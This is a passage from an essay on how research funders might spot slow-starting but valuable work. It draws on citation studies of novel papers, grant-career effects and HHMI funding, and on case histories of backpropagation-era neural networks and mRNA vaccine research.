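Wang and colleagues identified the top 1% of papers in each field by citations, for every citation window from one to fifteen years. They compared novel papers with papers that had no new pairs, adjusting for field, the number of references, the number of authors and whether the authors came from different countries. The table shows their estimates as percentage differences in the odds of being in the top 1%. Few papers reach the top 1%, so these are nearly the same as differences in probability. Each window counts 2001 as its first year, so the three-year window ends in December 2003.

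| Citation window | Moderately novel papers | Highly novel papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | −24% | −27% |
| 2 years | −19% | −25% |
| 3 years | −10% | (−3%) |
| 4 years | −7% | +15% |
| 5 years | (−4%) | +17% |
| 6 years | (−1%) | +26% |
| 7 years | (+2%) | +28% |
| 8 years | (+5%) | +32% |
| 9 years | +7% | +40% |
| 10 years | +9% | +43% |
| 11 years | +11% | +43% |
| 12 years | +9% | +46% |
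| 13 years | +11% | +49% |
| 14 years | +12% | +52% |
| 15 years | +13% | +57% |

The differences in parentheses are not statistically significant. Highly novel papers are clearly behind for two years, roughly level in the third, and ahead from the fourth. Moderately novel papers take nine years to pull ahead, and their advantage stays small.

A funder who reviews after three years is therefore not biased against highly novel papers, at least by this measure. But the funder sees none of the advantage those papers will have later, so it has no reason to favor them.

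The unadjusted differences are larger, partly because novel papers tend to have longer reference lists, and papers with long reference lists generally get more citations. After fifteen years, 0.90% of papers with no new pairs were in the top 1%, compared with 1.48% of moderately novel papers and 3.14% of highly novel ones. The adjusted figures are better for judging the effect of novelty, but the unadjusted ones are more useful to a funder who only wants to know where the outliers are.

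Even so, about 97% of highly novel papers never reached the top 1%. Their odds of ending up in the bottom 10% of their field, rather than in the middle 80%, were also 15% higher than those of other papers.

Highly novel papers are also so scarce that they make up only about 3% of the top 1% after fifteen years. About 81% of the papers in that top 1% had no new pairs. So even a funder that corrected perfectly for novelty would still miss most of the outliers that a three-year review misses.

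In Wang and colleagues' data, the correlation across all papers between being in the top 1% after three years and being there after fifteen was 0.45. If the two groups are about the same size, only about 45% of the eventual top 1% were already there after three years. Only about one in a hundred highly cited papers begins with almost no citations, so most of the papers that reached the top 1% later probably had decent early citations. A funder who renewed the top 10% of projects instead of the top 1% would catch many of them.

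### Citations from other fields

Wang and colleagues also counted citations from a paper's own field and from other fields separately, which showed two opposite effects hidden in the three-year result for highly novel papers. After three years, these papers had 30% lower odds of being in the top 1% by citations from their own field, but 40% higher odds by citations from other fields.

This suggests that a funder could improve a three-year review with little extra work by counting citations from other fields separately. That count can show some of the promise of highly novel work when the total count shows none. Highly novel work still had an advantage after fifteen years, when its odds were 95% higher for citations from other fields but not significantly different for citations from a paper's own field.

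Wang and colleagues think resistance from the home field may explain part of this pattern. The work may also be more useful in other fields, as Zachary's map of friendships was. Citation counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

Highly novel papers also appeared in journals with impact factors about 17% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers. But even in leading journals, novel papers started slowly compared with other papers in the same journals, so less prominent journals probably don't fully explain the slow start.

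### How well early citations predict later ones

Stern (2014) is more optimistic about early citations, even in fields where evaluators often assume they accumulate too slowly to be useful. *High-Ranked Social Science Journal Articles Can Be Identified from Early Citation Information* examined 8,715 economics articles and 2,983 political science articles from 2006. Of the articles in the top 1% by citations at the end of 2012, 70% in economics and 73% in political science were already in the top 1% at the end of 2008. By then, the economics articles had received only 22% of the citations they would have by the end of 2012.

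An earlier review would have done much worse. Of the economics papers that eventually ranked in the top 1%, only 17% were already there at the end of 2006, compared with 47% at the end of 2007, the third year.

Stern's 70% and the 45% from Wang and colleagues' data probably differ partly because of how long each study followed its papers. Stern followed articles for only seven calendar years, so a paper that rose in its tenth year couldn't count as a miss. The fields and publication years also differ, so we can't attribute the whole gap to study length. In Stern's own check on economics articles from 1999, citations through 2001 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with citations through 2005, but only 0.75 with citations through 2012.

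These comparisons also slightly overstate how well early citations predict the final total, because the total includes them. When Stern compared citations from 2006 and 2007 with only those from 2008 to 2012, the correlation in economics was 0.69. That is still high, and a funder with no other information should look at early citations.

In 2013, Jian Wang, first author on the novelty study, compared the early citations of papers published in 1980 with their totals after 31 years. Stern reports that the rank correlation with the 31-year total was 0.27 for citations after one year, 0.75 after three, 0.87 after five and 0.95 after ten.

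The correlation of 0.75 after three years describes the ranking of all papers. Much of that ranking is easy to predict, because many papers receive few citations both early and later. The correlation is lower among highly cited papers, which are the ones a funder looking for outliers cares about.

There are two likely reasons for this. First, highly cited papers tend to collect citations for longer, as the physics papers discussed earlier did, so the first three years contain a smaller share of the total. Second, looking only at papers that did very well removes the easy comparisons between successes and failures, and we learn little from a few more or fewer early citations when comparing one success with another.

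Giving slow fields more time would not fix this. Fields do differ in how quickly their papers are cited. Stern cites a study of papers from 1999 in which citations through the end of 2001 had a correlation of 0.93 with citations through 2005 in biochemistry and molecular biology, but 0.80 in mathematics. However, papers within a field differ even more, and adjusting for field does not make short citation windows more accurate.

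Information about the paper itself helps more, though only for very early reviews. *How to improve the prediction based on citation impact percentiles for years* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Wang, 2013) studied 475,391 papers from 1980. Citations in the first year explained 9% of the variation in the papers' citation rank after 31 years. Adding the journal's impact factor raised this to 19%, and adding the number of authors, references and pages raised it to 25%. With two years of citations, the same additions raised the figure from 35% to 43%, but after about three years this information made no difference.

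A funder who uses impact factors this way will make better predictions on average but will underrate highly novel papers, which tend to appear in less prominent journals. Counting a paper's references would partly offset this, because novel papers tend to have more.

### What happens to researchers who are turned down

So far, we have assumed that a project's later success doesn't depend on the funder's decision. But a grant can create some of the success that later reviewers take as evidence of quality. Sociologists call this the Matthew effect, in which people who have already succeeded find it easier to succeed again.

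*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared applicants to the main Dutch grant program for young scientists who scored just above the funding threshold with those who scored just below it. The two groups had almost the same scores, so they should have been about equally promising. If their careers then diverged, the grant was probably the reason.

Applicants who narrowly won a grant went on to collect more than twice as much research funding as those who narrowly lost. Among applicants from 2000 to 2008, the narrow winners also had a 50% greater chance of being a professor at the start of 2018, according to *Inequality in science funding* (2018), a university press release. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* attributes the funding gap partly to winners having more resources for new applications and partly to losers no longer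 applying.

This makes it hard for a funder to learn from its mistakes. If it turns down a project that would have become an outlier and the researcher leaves the field, the funder will never see the success it missed. The projects it renewed will do better than the ones it rejected, partly because it renewed them, which makes the review look more accurate than it was.

Bol and colleagues measured grants and careers, so their results don't show how much good research was lost. The narrow winners may have used the money about as well as the narrow losers would have. Bol suggested that funders contact people who narrowly missed a grant and encourage them to apply again. This costs little, and it addresses the part of the gap that comes from people giving up.

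### Longer grants at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute

A funder could also wait longer before judging. The best-known evidence on this is from *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011), which studies biomedical scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private American organization that funds people instead of specific projects. HHMI tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success and lets its scientists change direction. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American government funder of medical research, usually funds defined projects, reviews them more often and is less forgiving of failure.

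Azoulay and colleagues followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995, and tracked their work through 2006. HHMI chooses people who are already doing well, so comparing them with ordinary NIH grantees would have been unfair. Azoulay and colleagues instead compared them mainly with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes, and also with 92 who had NIH MERIT awards, which go to especially promising projects. They weighted the comparison scientists to resemble the HHMI group before its appointment, and compared how each group's output changed.

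They estimated that an HHMI appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers than the prize winners did, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited work from before the appointment. Judging by the keywords of their papers, they were also more likely to take up new topics. We would expect more hits and more flops if the appointment led people to take bigger risks.

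However, HHMI may have picked people whose promise did not yet show in their publications, and no weighting can fully correct for that. The appointments also came with generous funding, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the time. All of these scientists already had strong records, so the results support giving proven researchers more time but are much less informative for a funder making a thousand first grants to people it barely knows.

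Klein was an HHMI investigator when his group published the valproic acid paper. The paper is an appealing example of what such funding can produce, but one paper isn't enough to show that he needed the funding.

### A worked example of staged funding

In a hypothetical example with round numbers, a funder makes 1,000 first grants, and 10 of the projects are outliers. After three years, the funder reviews all 1,000 projects and renews 100. Five of the outliers are among the renewed projects, and the other five are among the 900 that are not renewed.

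The 50% figure is a guess. The 45% overlap from Wang and colleagues' data applies to a funder who renews only the top 1%, and one who renews 10% should do better. But judging papers by their citations is easier than judging projects, some of which will have published nothing after three years.

Suppose the funder worries about the five it missed and renews 20 more projects, which it draws at random from the 900. On average, this recovers

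20 × 5/900 ≈ 0.11

of an outlier. There is about an 11% chance of catching even one. To recover one outlier on average, the funder would need 180 random renewals, more than it made in the first place. If it could instead improve its review so that it caught six outliers rather than five, it would get the same benefit for free.

Choosing the extra projects by novelty works better, but not by much. About nine of the 900 projects would be highly novel by Wang and colleagues' definition. Papers like these were about 3.2 times as likely as the average paper to reach the top 1%. If the same ratio holds for the outliers the review missed, renewing all nine would recover about 0.16 of an outlier. That is more than the 20 random renewals would recover, at less than half the cost, but the funder would still most likely recover none.

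#### Small, long grants to everyone

The funder could also skip the review and divide the money for the 100 renewals among all 1,000 projects. Each would get a tenth of a renewal, perhaps as a small grant that lasts many years. This would keep all 10 outliers funded. Bol has asked whether spreading smaller grants over more people would be more efficient.

Whether the small grants are better depends on how much a tenth of a renewal accomplishes. The staged approach fully funds five outliers. If a tenth of the money achieves a fraction g of what a full renewal would, the small grants achieve the equivalent of fully funding 10g outliers, which is more than five if g is above one half. In general, the small grants do better if g is larger than the share of outliers that the review would catch, so the case for them gets stronger as the review gets worse.

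For most projects, g is probably well below one half. A tenth of a salary won't keep a researcher in the field, and a tenth of a laboratory may produce nothing. The approach makes more sense for people who have a secure position and need only a little money to continue, such as a mathematician who wants to visit collaborators. It also has a larger effect if it stops people from giving up, as many of the narrow losers in the Netherlands did.

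Delaying the review until year nine, when even moderately novel papers have pulled ahead, would require the funder to support all 1,000 projects for another six years. At the original rate, that would cost the same as 2,000 more first grants. A funder working toward a cut-off date may also not have six years to wait.

#### Expert opinion

Experts can judge a project's results before anyone has cited them. If the funder replaced citations with expert opinion for all 100 renewals, it would gain only if the experts caught more than five of the 10 outliers. It could instead keep the citation-based review and let experts choose the 20 extra projects. The experts would then need to catch far fewer outliers to be useful, because finding just one of the five missed outliers would be nine times as good as a random draw.

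They might not manage even this. Stern notes that journal reviewers can predict citations to some extent, since the papers they accept are later cited more than the papers they reject, but that the evidence for grant reviewers is mixed. Wang and colleagues cite a field experiment by Boudreau and colleagues at an American medical school, in which evaluators gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals. The experiment measured novelty by how many pairs of medical subject terms in a proposal had never appeared together in earlier literature. Reviewers also repeatedly rejected the biochemist Katalin Karikó's grant applications to work on messenger RNA, which later became the basis of widely used vaccines.

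The choice of experts probably matters a great deal. Specialists in a project's own field are often the people who decide whether to cite it, so their opinions will tend to repeat the errors in the citation counts. Researchers in other fields were quicker to cite highly novel papers. For the 20 extra renewals, the funder should probably ask people who might use the results, even if they know less about how the work was done.

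## Neural networks from 1986 to 2012

Backpropagation is the standard method of training neural networks, and almost all current AI systems depend on it. Experts saw its promise soon after a well-known paper described it in 1986, but neural networks were out of favor for much of the time until 2012, when one won an image recognition contest by a wide margin. The case shows that recognizing an idea early can achieve little if other things the idea needs are missing.

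### How backpropagation works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through a smooth function. Training means changing the weights so that the network's output gets closer to the right answer. The hard part is working out how much each weight contributed to the error. A programmer could change one weight slightly, run the network again, and repeat this for every weight, but a network with a million weights would need about a million runs for a single adjustment. Backpropagation gets the same information from one backward pass. It starts with the errors at the output and works back through the connections. If unit j has total input sⱼ, applies the function f, and feeds units k through weights wⱼₖ, its error signal is

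δⱼ = f′(sⱼ) × Σ wⱼₖ δₖ, summed over all units k that receive input from j.

The effect of a weight on the error is then the error signal of the unit it leads to, multiplied by the output of the unit it comes from. Finding these effects for all the weights takes surprisingly little computation. Griewank (2012) explains in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that for calculations made up of additions and multiplications, finding all the derivatives takes at most three times as many multiplications as the calculation itself, however many inputs there are.

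### Repeated invention

Frank Rosenblatt, who built some of the first neural networks, used the term "back-propagating" in 1962, but he had only rules of thumb for passing errors backward. His units were either on or off, and a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful derivative. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published an influential critique of such networks, in which they gave their intuitive judgment that adding more layers would be fruitless.

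Researchers in other fields already had much of the mathematics of backpropagation. Control theorists understood the method in the early 1960s, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015). Jürgen Schmidhuber's survey *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits the first explicit description of its efficient form to Seppo Linnainmaa's 1970 master's thesis, written in Helsinki. Linnainmaa did not mention neural networks; he wanted to estimate how rounding errors affect the result of a long calculation. He published the work in English only in 1976 and did not promote it as an efficient way to compute derivatives, so few people noticed it until the mathematician Andreas Griewank phoned him in the late 1980s.

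Paul Werbos discussed using backpropagation in neural networks in his 1974 doctoral dissertation. According to Liu's *backstory of backpropagation*, Werbos had developed it by 1971 but could not get it published until around 1982. David Rumelhart reinvented it in 1982, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each published a version in 1985. Griewank rediscovered it in 1987, a year after the famous 1986 paper, when a colleague challenged him to find a function whose derivatives took a lot of computation.

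The main contribution of *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) was to show that the units between a neural network's input and output learn useful features of the data without anyone specifying them. In a 2018 interview quoted in *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022), Geoffrey Hinton agreed that many people had invented backpropagation before him, and said that these learned features were what interested psychologists and eventually AI researchers.

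The twelve years between Werbos's dissertation and the 1986 paper were a recognition delay, but it may not have slowed progress much, because even if his work had been better known, only the computers of the 1970s would have been available. Minsky later told an interviewer that in the 1960s a learning method was considered "efficient" if it needed a few thousand trials, whereas by the time of the interview a million was acceptable.

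### The response to the 1986 paper

Neural networks received plenty of attention in the years after 1986. By early 1988, hundreds of new companies were using them, according to the McGovern Foundation's *Feb. 15, 1988*. The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* reported that Caltech and the Marine Biological Laboratory were turning students away from their neural network courses and programs. It also described a study for DARPA, the American military's research agency, that suggested spending more than $400 million on the field over eight years.

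Some of this enthusiasm was for other kinds of neural network. But in 1990 Bernard Widrow, who had worked on neural networks since the early 1960s, called the publication of backpropagation unquestionably the field's most influential development of the past decade. Backpropagation also had practical uses early on. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Bell Labs used it to train a network to read handwritten zip codes, and banks later used similar networks to read the amounts on checks.

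A funder who reviewed backpropagation after three years would therefore have renewed its funding. The later delay was mainly a maturation delay. Citations to the 1986 paper rose much further after 2012, so a measure such as the beauty coefficient could make the paper look more neglected than it was.

Long short-term memory (LSTM), a type of network for sequences such as speech or text, had a quieter early reception. In earlier networks of this kind, error signals tended to fade or blow up as backpropagation carried them back over many time steps. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) solved this by giving the network memory cells through which the error flows unchanged, with gates that learn when to open and close. The network solved problems with long time gaps that no earlier network of this type had solved, but the problems were artificial.

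Most of the paper's citations came from the mid-2010s onward, when companies were using LSTM for speech recognition and translation. According to Nature, it was still the tenth most cited paper in 2023. Schmidhuber told the journal that some old AI papers get less recognition partly because their ideas came before they were feasible. LSTM was probably delayed both because fewer people noticed it at first and because those who did would have struggled to train a large network.

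### The lean years

Neural networks lost ground to methods that worked better on the data then available. The most important was the support-vector machine, introduced in 1992, which separates categories by finding the boundary with the widest margin between them. It did very well on small datasets. Its training problem is also convex, so any solution that can't be improved by small changes is the best one overall. Neural networks lack this guarantee, so their training can get stuck in a poor solution.

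In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) describe 1995 to 2007 as a period when institutional support was rare and conferences rejected papers on neural networks. A computer vision researcher told them that only five laboratories in the world could get the networks to work, and that his own had tried and failed. He also remembered that nobody in the laboratory wanted to have lunch with LeCun when he visited.

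Backpropagation is a harder case for staged funding than a project that looks unpromising at its first review. It would have passed a review in 1989 but might well have failed one in 1999. By then experts had good reason to doubt it, because they had seen a decade of work and a rival that performed better. When LeCun told the researcher's laboratory that his ten-layer network did as well as a support-vector machine, they asked what was new about that. He replied that there wasn't enough data yet, which turned out to be a good answer but would have sounded like an excuse at the time.

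In 2007 the main machine learning conference, NIPS, turned down papers from the small group around Hinton, LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. The group organized its own meeting at a nearby hotel and drove participants there. LeCun presented results in which neural networks beat support-vector machines, and argued that researchers should not reject a method that works just because they lack a theorem for it.

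### The Canadian program

The group's best-known supporter was the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which brings together researchers from different universities to work on long-term questions. CIFAR quotes Hinton as saying he moved to Canada in 1987 partly because the institute had offered him a fellowship. In 2004 Hinton, Bengio, David Fleet and others proposed a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, which Hinton led for ten years.

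The early members included LeCun, Andrew Ng, Sebastian Seung, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, along with the Canadian researchers Richard Zemel, Brendan Frey and Nando de Freitas. This list comes from *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), an article on CIFAR's own website. The program's first summer school, in 2005, lasted a week and had 28 participants.

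CIFAR programs run for five years and most are renewed at least once, according to Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams*. On that schedule, Hinton's program would have come up for renewal around 2009, three years before the result that made it famous.

Cardon and colleagues exaggerate when they describe CIFAR as the group's only source of support in the lean years. Hinton also had money from Canada's national research council for science and engineering. From 1998 to 2001 he ran a research unit in London that the Gatsby Charitable Foundation had paid to set up. LeCun worked in industry for much of the period. CIFAR's program began in 2004, nine years into the lean period, so it can't explain how the researchers got through the 1990s.

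CIFAR's support probably mattered more for bringing these researchers together and training students. In 2006 Hinton introduced the term "deep learning" for networks with many layers, and the group promoted unsupervised pre-training, in which a network first learns patterns in unlabeled data. In a 2015 review, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that this work had helped revive interest in the field but had since been overshadowed by ordinary training on labeled examples. Schmidhuber quotes the passage in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)* and objects that his own laboratory had already switched from pre-training to ordinary labeled training in the 1990s. On either account, the technique that helped revive the field was not the one that won in 2012. CIFAR did well to support these researchers, even though one of their main ideas turned out to be largely unnecessary.

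### The 2012 result

ImageNet is a collection of labeled photographs. Its annual contest used about 1.2 million of them for training, in 1,000 categories, and entrants had to write programs that could label new ones. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two of Hinton's students in Toronto, entered a neural network with him. It had an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. (An error means that the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses.)

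The researcher who had avoided lunch with LeCun recalled that the top three programs before this had been within a percentage point of each other. He said established computer vision researchers were stunned that a newcomer had made about ten years of their work obsolete. He also remembered Fei-Fei Li, who led the creation of ImageNet, asking LeCun whether these networks were really different from those he had invented in the 1980s, and LeCun answering that they were "exactly the same".

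They were not quite the same. Three things had changed since the 1980s:

| What was missing | What supplied it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power | Graphics processors that researchers could program for general calculations | From about 2007 |
| Labeled data | ImageNet | 2009 |
| Training techniques | Better starting weights, simpler unit functions, and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training | 2010 to 2012 |

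Large networks, large datasets and fast computers depended on each other. A large network needs many examples, or it will memorize the ones it has, and processing many examples requires a fast computer. A funder who had supplied only one of the three in 1995 might therefore have seen little improvement and concluded that neural networks didn't work.

### Whether more money would have helped

Patrick Winston, a professor at MIT, thought computing power was decisive. He told Discover, in *We Almost Gave Up On Building Artificial Brains*, that there were "no impressive results until computers grew up". LeCun's reply to Li also supports this view, since if an old design suddenly wins, something other than the design must have changed.

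We can roughly estimate the size of the obstacle. In 2012, Krizhevsky's network took five to six days to train on two graphics processors made for video games. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the same money would have bought about 1/180 as much computing in 1997 (2^(15/2) ≈ 180), and the same training run would have taken almost three years. Researchers usually need many runs to get a new network working.

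A bigger budget can make up for some of this. If the cost of computing halves every h years, multiplying the budget by k brings an experiment forward by

h × log₂(k) years.

With h equal to two, spending ten times as much brings the result forward by about 6.6 years, and spending a hundred times as much brings it forward by about 13. A funder could therefore in principle have moved the result into the late 1990s, but only by spending a hundred times as much on computers for a method that most experts had given up on.

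A larger field would also have needed ImageNet's data. Li's team collected the photographs from the web and paid people online to label them, and neither the photographs nor the workforce existed on that scale in the mid-1990s. If nobody could have built ImageNet before 2009, a larger field could have brought this particular result forward by at most three years.

Speech recognition was another possible demonstration, besides image recognition. Speech researchers had large collections of transcribed recordings by the early 1990s, and neural networks started to beat the older speech recognition methods around 2010. With more funding, that might have happened some years earlier.

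The training techniques are the best evidence that more money would have helped. Discovering them required no new hardware, and some make the calculations simpler. If only five laboratories could train these networks, then with many more people working on the problem, someone would probably have found the techniques sooner, or at least spread the knowledge. Instead, students moved to support-vector machines. One of the French pioneers of deep learning told Cardon and colleagues that specialists in optimization spent about ten years writing thousands of papers on convex methods that then failed on large datasets.

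However, researchers might not have known a technique was useful until they could try it on a large network. Dropout, for instance, mainly helps networks big enough to memorize their training data. The techniques also arrived within about five years of the hardware, which suggests that cheap computing made them easier to find.

More funding for neural network research in the 1990s could probably have brought the 2012 result forward by a few years, but not by fifteen. It would have had little effect on the price of computers, which fell because of much larger markets such as office software and games. A funder in the 2000s might have sped up progress more by paying for a large labeled dataset, the one missing requirement that a single project could supply.

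### Keeping a small group at work

If money could not have removed most of the delay, the best argument for supporting Hinton's group is that it was ready when the delay ended. Only three years passed between the release of ImageNet and the winning network. The computer vision researcher thought the result depended on Krizhevsky's unusual skill at getting graphics processors to work together, and Krizhevsky worked in a laboratory where people still believed in large neural networks. Without such laboratories, someone else would presumably have built a similar network, but it could have taken several more years.

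Supporting the group also cost little compared with the $400 million that the DARPA study had suggested. Its leading members had university positions by the time of the 2004 program, so a small, long-term grant could achieve a lot. They could also make progress before the missing pieces arrived. Reading checks was a real test of the method, though it was much easier than recognizing a thousand kinds of object.

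We know about the small group of neural network researchers because they succeeded, so their example doesn't show that funders should support every small group that asks for more time. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by writing down millions of facts and rules by hand. Its team also kept working for decades while most of the field lost interest, but had far less success. A funder comparing the two groups in 1999 would have found committed researchers in both, saying that their system would work once it was big enough.

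Funders could see at the time that neural networks needed faster computers and more data, both of which were getting cheaper every year without their help. Cyc mostly needed more human labor, which was not getting cheaper. A funder can therefore ask what a stalled idea is missing, whether anyone else is supplying it, and roughly when it will arrive. In 1999 the answers would have been very uncertain, and a small grant would have made sense only if a result ten or fifteen years later was still worth having.

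## Messenger RNA from 1990 to 2020

Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines are probably the best-known recent case of funders passing over an idea that later proved valuable. The biochemist Katalin Karikó spent the 1990s at the University of Pennsylvania trying to make mRNA usable as a medicine, but reviewers kept rejecting her grant applications. In 2005 she and the immunologist Drew Weissman solved one of the main problems. The two mRNA vaccines that regulators authorized against COVID-19 in late 2020 used their solution, and they shared a Nobel Prize in 2023. The recognition delay for the 2005 result was only about five to eight years, much shorter than the decades of neglect described in the popular version of the story.

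### Why injected mRNA caused inflammation

A cell makes a protein by copying a gene into mRNA and following the mRNA's instructions. If doctors could get laboratory-made mRNA into a patient's cells, the cells would make whatever protein it encoded, such as a missing hormone or a harmless piece of a virus that trains the immune system. In 1990 Philip Felgner and colleagues injected mRNA into the muscles of mice, which then made the encoded protein. This history comes from *Discoveries concerning nucleoside base modifications* (2023), a scientific background paper by two members of the Nobel committee.

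Most researchers in the area initially preferred DNA, which is more stable. Many thought mRNA would fall apart too quickly to be useful.

Laboratory-made mRNA also caused inflammation. Human cells have sensors, including Toll-like receptors, that detect RNA from viruses and bacteria. When laboratory-made mRNA sets off these sensors, cells release inflammatory signals and make less protein. A patient would therefore get side effects and little of the intended protein.

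Karikó and Weissman began working together in the late 1990s. They added laboratory-made mRNA to dendritic cells, which detect infections and alert the rest of the immune system, and found that the mRNA activated the cells. This seemed promising at first, because activated dendritic cells are better at starting an immune response. It took several more years to show how much the activation mattered and what caused it.

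### The 2005 experiments

RNA is a chain of four kinds of building block, called nucleosides. After making an RNA chain, cells chemically modify some of its nucleosides, and mammals do this much more than bacteria. *Suppression of RNA Recognition by Toll-like Receptors* (Karikó, Buckstein and colleagues, 2005) tested whether the immune system uses these modifications to tell the body's own RNA from a microbe's.

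They first gave human dendritic cells RNA from different natural sources. Bacterial RNA caused a strong inflammatory response, and so did RNA from mitochondria, the parts of our cells that descend from bacteria. Most mammalian RNA caused a weak response. The most heavily modified kind, mammalian transfer RNA, caused no detectable response.

This fit the hypothesis, but natural RNAs differ in many ways besides their modifications. The team therefore made RNAs in the laboratory that had the same sequence and differed only in whether one or two of the four nucleosides were replaced with a modified version. They tested five modifications on cell lines engineered to carry particular sensors. Unmodified RNA activated all three sensors studied. All five modifications blocked activation of two of the sensors, and two of the five also blocked activation of the third.

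In dendritic cells grown in culture, modifications to several nucleosides reduced the response. In dendritic cells taken directly from blood, only modifications to uridine, one of RNA's four nucleosides, prevented it. One of these replaces uridine with pseudouridine, which is common in natural RNA. The team also checked that modified RNA entered the cells and survived there as well as unmodified RNA did, so the weaker response was not simply due to less RNA.

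A usable medicine also had to produce enough protein, and Karikó and Weissman did not show until 2008 that mRNA containing pseudouridine produces more protein than ordinary mRNA. The COVID-19 mRNA vaccines use a derivative of pseudouridine that later work found to be even better.

### Refused grants and a quiet reception

Karikó came to Penn in 1989 and worked on using mRNA to deliver proteins that would prevent blood clots. Drawing on her memoir, Yale Scientific (2024) reports that reviewers repeatedly rejected her grant applications because they considered the research too risky and slow. She acknowledged that she "published more slowly than others". Her account doesn't show how strong the applications looked compared with those that won funding, so the reviewers' reports would be useful.

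Penn demoted Katalin Karikó in 1995. Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* attributes this to her bosses' view that the mRNA work was unproductive, and Medical Brief's *Researcher demoted by university wins Nobel Prize* to her failure to get funding. Both are probably true, since a department that expects grants tends to see researchers without them as unproductive. Penn also refused her a tenure-track post, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó she was 'not of faculty quality'* (2023). She left for BioNTech, a German mRNA company, in 2013, and later told the Nobel organization that she had been "kicked out" of Penn (Fortune, 2023).

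The demotion came ten years before the 2005 discovery that won the prize, so reviewers in the early 1990s could not have overlooked that discovery. They refused to bet that someone would make mRNA work, at a time when nobody knew how to stop the inflammation it caused.

Grants in 1991 might have led to the discovery a few years sooner, though it's hard to be confident. Chemists had known about pseudouridine since 1951, and an experiment more than 40 years before the 2005 paper had already hinted that uridine was involved in the immune response to RNA. But biologists worked out which sensors detect DNA and RNA only between about 2000 and 2004, and Karikó didn't have an immunologist as a partner until the late 1990s.

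The 2005 paper "received little attention at the time", according to the Nobel Prize background paper. Several academics told Times Higher Education that *Nature* had rejected it without sending it to reviewers. However, the paper's acknowledgments list three grants from the National Institutes of Health, so public money did support the crucial experiments.

The paper's presentation of the result may have contributed to the quiet reception. The full title mentions the "evolutionary origin of RNA", and the possibility of using the finding to design medicines appears only in the last clause of the discussion. Penn Medicine (2005) likewise announced the finding as a discovery about how the immune system distinguishes the body from invaders. A vaccine developer could have read the announcement without realizing it was relevant to vaccines.

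Citation data don't show how neglected the paper was. Academia Europaea's *Karikó Katalin*, an undated list of her publications, lists 995 citations for it and 1,068 for her 2004 paper on one of the sensors. Without yearly counts, we can't calculate the paper's beauty coefficient or tell how many of its citations came before the pandemic.

Chaleplioglou, Selinopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Awakening Sleeping Beauties from articles on mRNA vaccines against COVID-19*, listed 28 sleeping beauties, and the 2005 paper isn't one of them. But they selected papers by searching for the term "mRNA vaccine", so they may never have tested the 2005 paper. They also used a threshold beauty coefficient of only 7, and some of the scores they report look too high for the number of citations the papers received.

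### When the money arrived

Investment is a better guide to when people recognized the idea.

| Year | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2000 | CureVac starts in Germany, using mRNA without modified nucleosides |
| 2005 | Karikó and Weissman publish their result |
| 2008 | BioNTech starts, aiming at personalized cancer vaccines |
| 2010 | Moderna starts in the United States, aiming to reprogram cells and deliver therapeutic proteins |
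| 2011 | DARPA awards about $33 million to CureVac and two partners |
| 2013 | AstraZeneca pays Moderna $240 million up front, and DARPA awards Moderna up to $25 million |

Not all of this money was a response to the 2005 paper. CureVac was founded before the paper came out. BioNTech's founders, Uğur Şahin and Özlem Türeci, were already publishing on how to improve mRNA in 2006, and they might well have started a company without it. Moderna is better evidence of the paper's influence, because it built its approach on modified mRNA and named itself after the phrase "modified RNA". The delay was five years if Moderna's founding counts as recognition, and eight if recognition came only with the large investments and BioNTech's hiring of Karikó in 2013.

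The thirty years in the popular story therefore cover three periods. From 1990 to 2005, the inflammation problem had no solution. Recognizing the solution took another five to eight years, and turning it into a product took the remaining seven to ten. Measured from publication in 2005, the maturation delay was fifteen years, about two to three times the recognition delay.

A funder who reviewed the project in 2008 might still have dropped it, as often happens to research that gathers citations slowly. But by 2013, the funder would have seen that large companies wanted it.

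American public funding before the pandemic was modest. *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (Lalani et al., 2023) found $337 million of direct investment from 1985 to 2019, just under $10 million a year on average. The National Institutes of Health provided $116 million, the Department of Defense $72 million, and BARDA, the government agency that funds the development of emergency medicines, $148 million. Lalani considers the total conservative. Health Policy Watch's *U.S. Government Invested $31.9 Billion in mRNA Vaccine Research and Procurement* reports that another $5.9 billion contributed indirectly.

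### The other parts of the vaccine

Modified nucleosides were of little use unless the mRNA could get into cells. Researchers had used small fatty bubbles to carry mRNA into cells as early as 1978. In 1987 Felgner introduced positively charged fats, which bind negatively charged RNA much better but caused side effects in animals.

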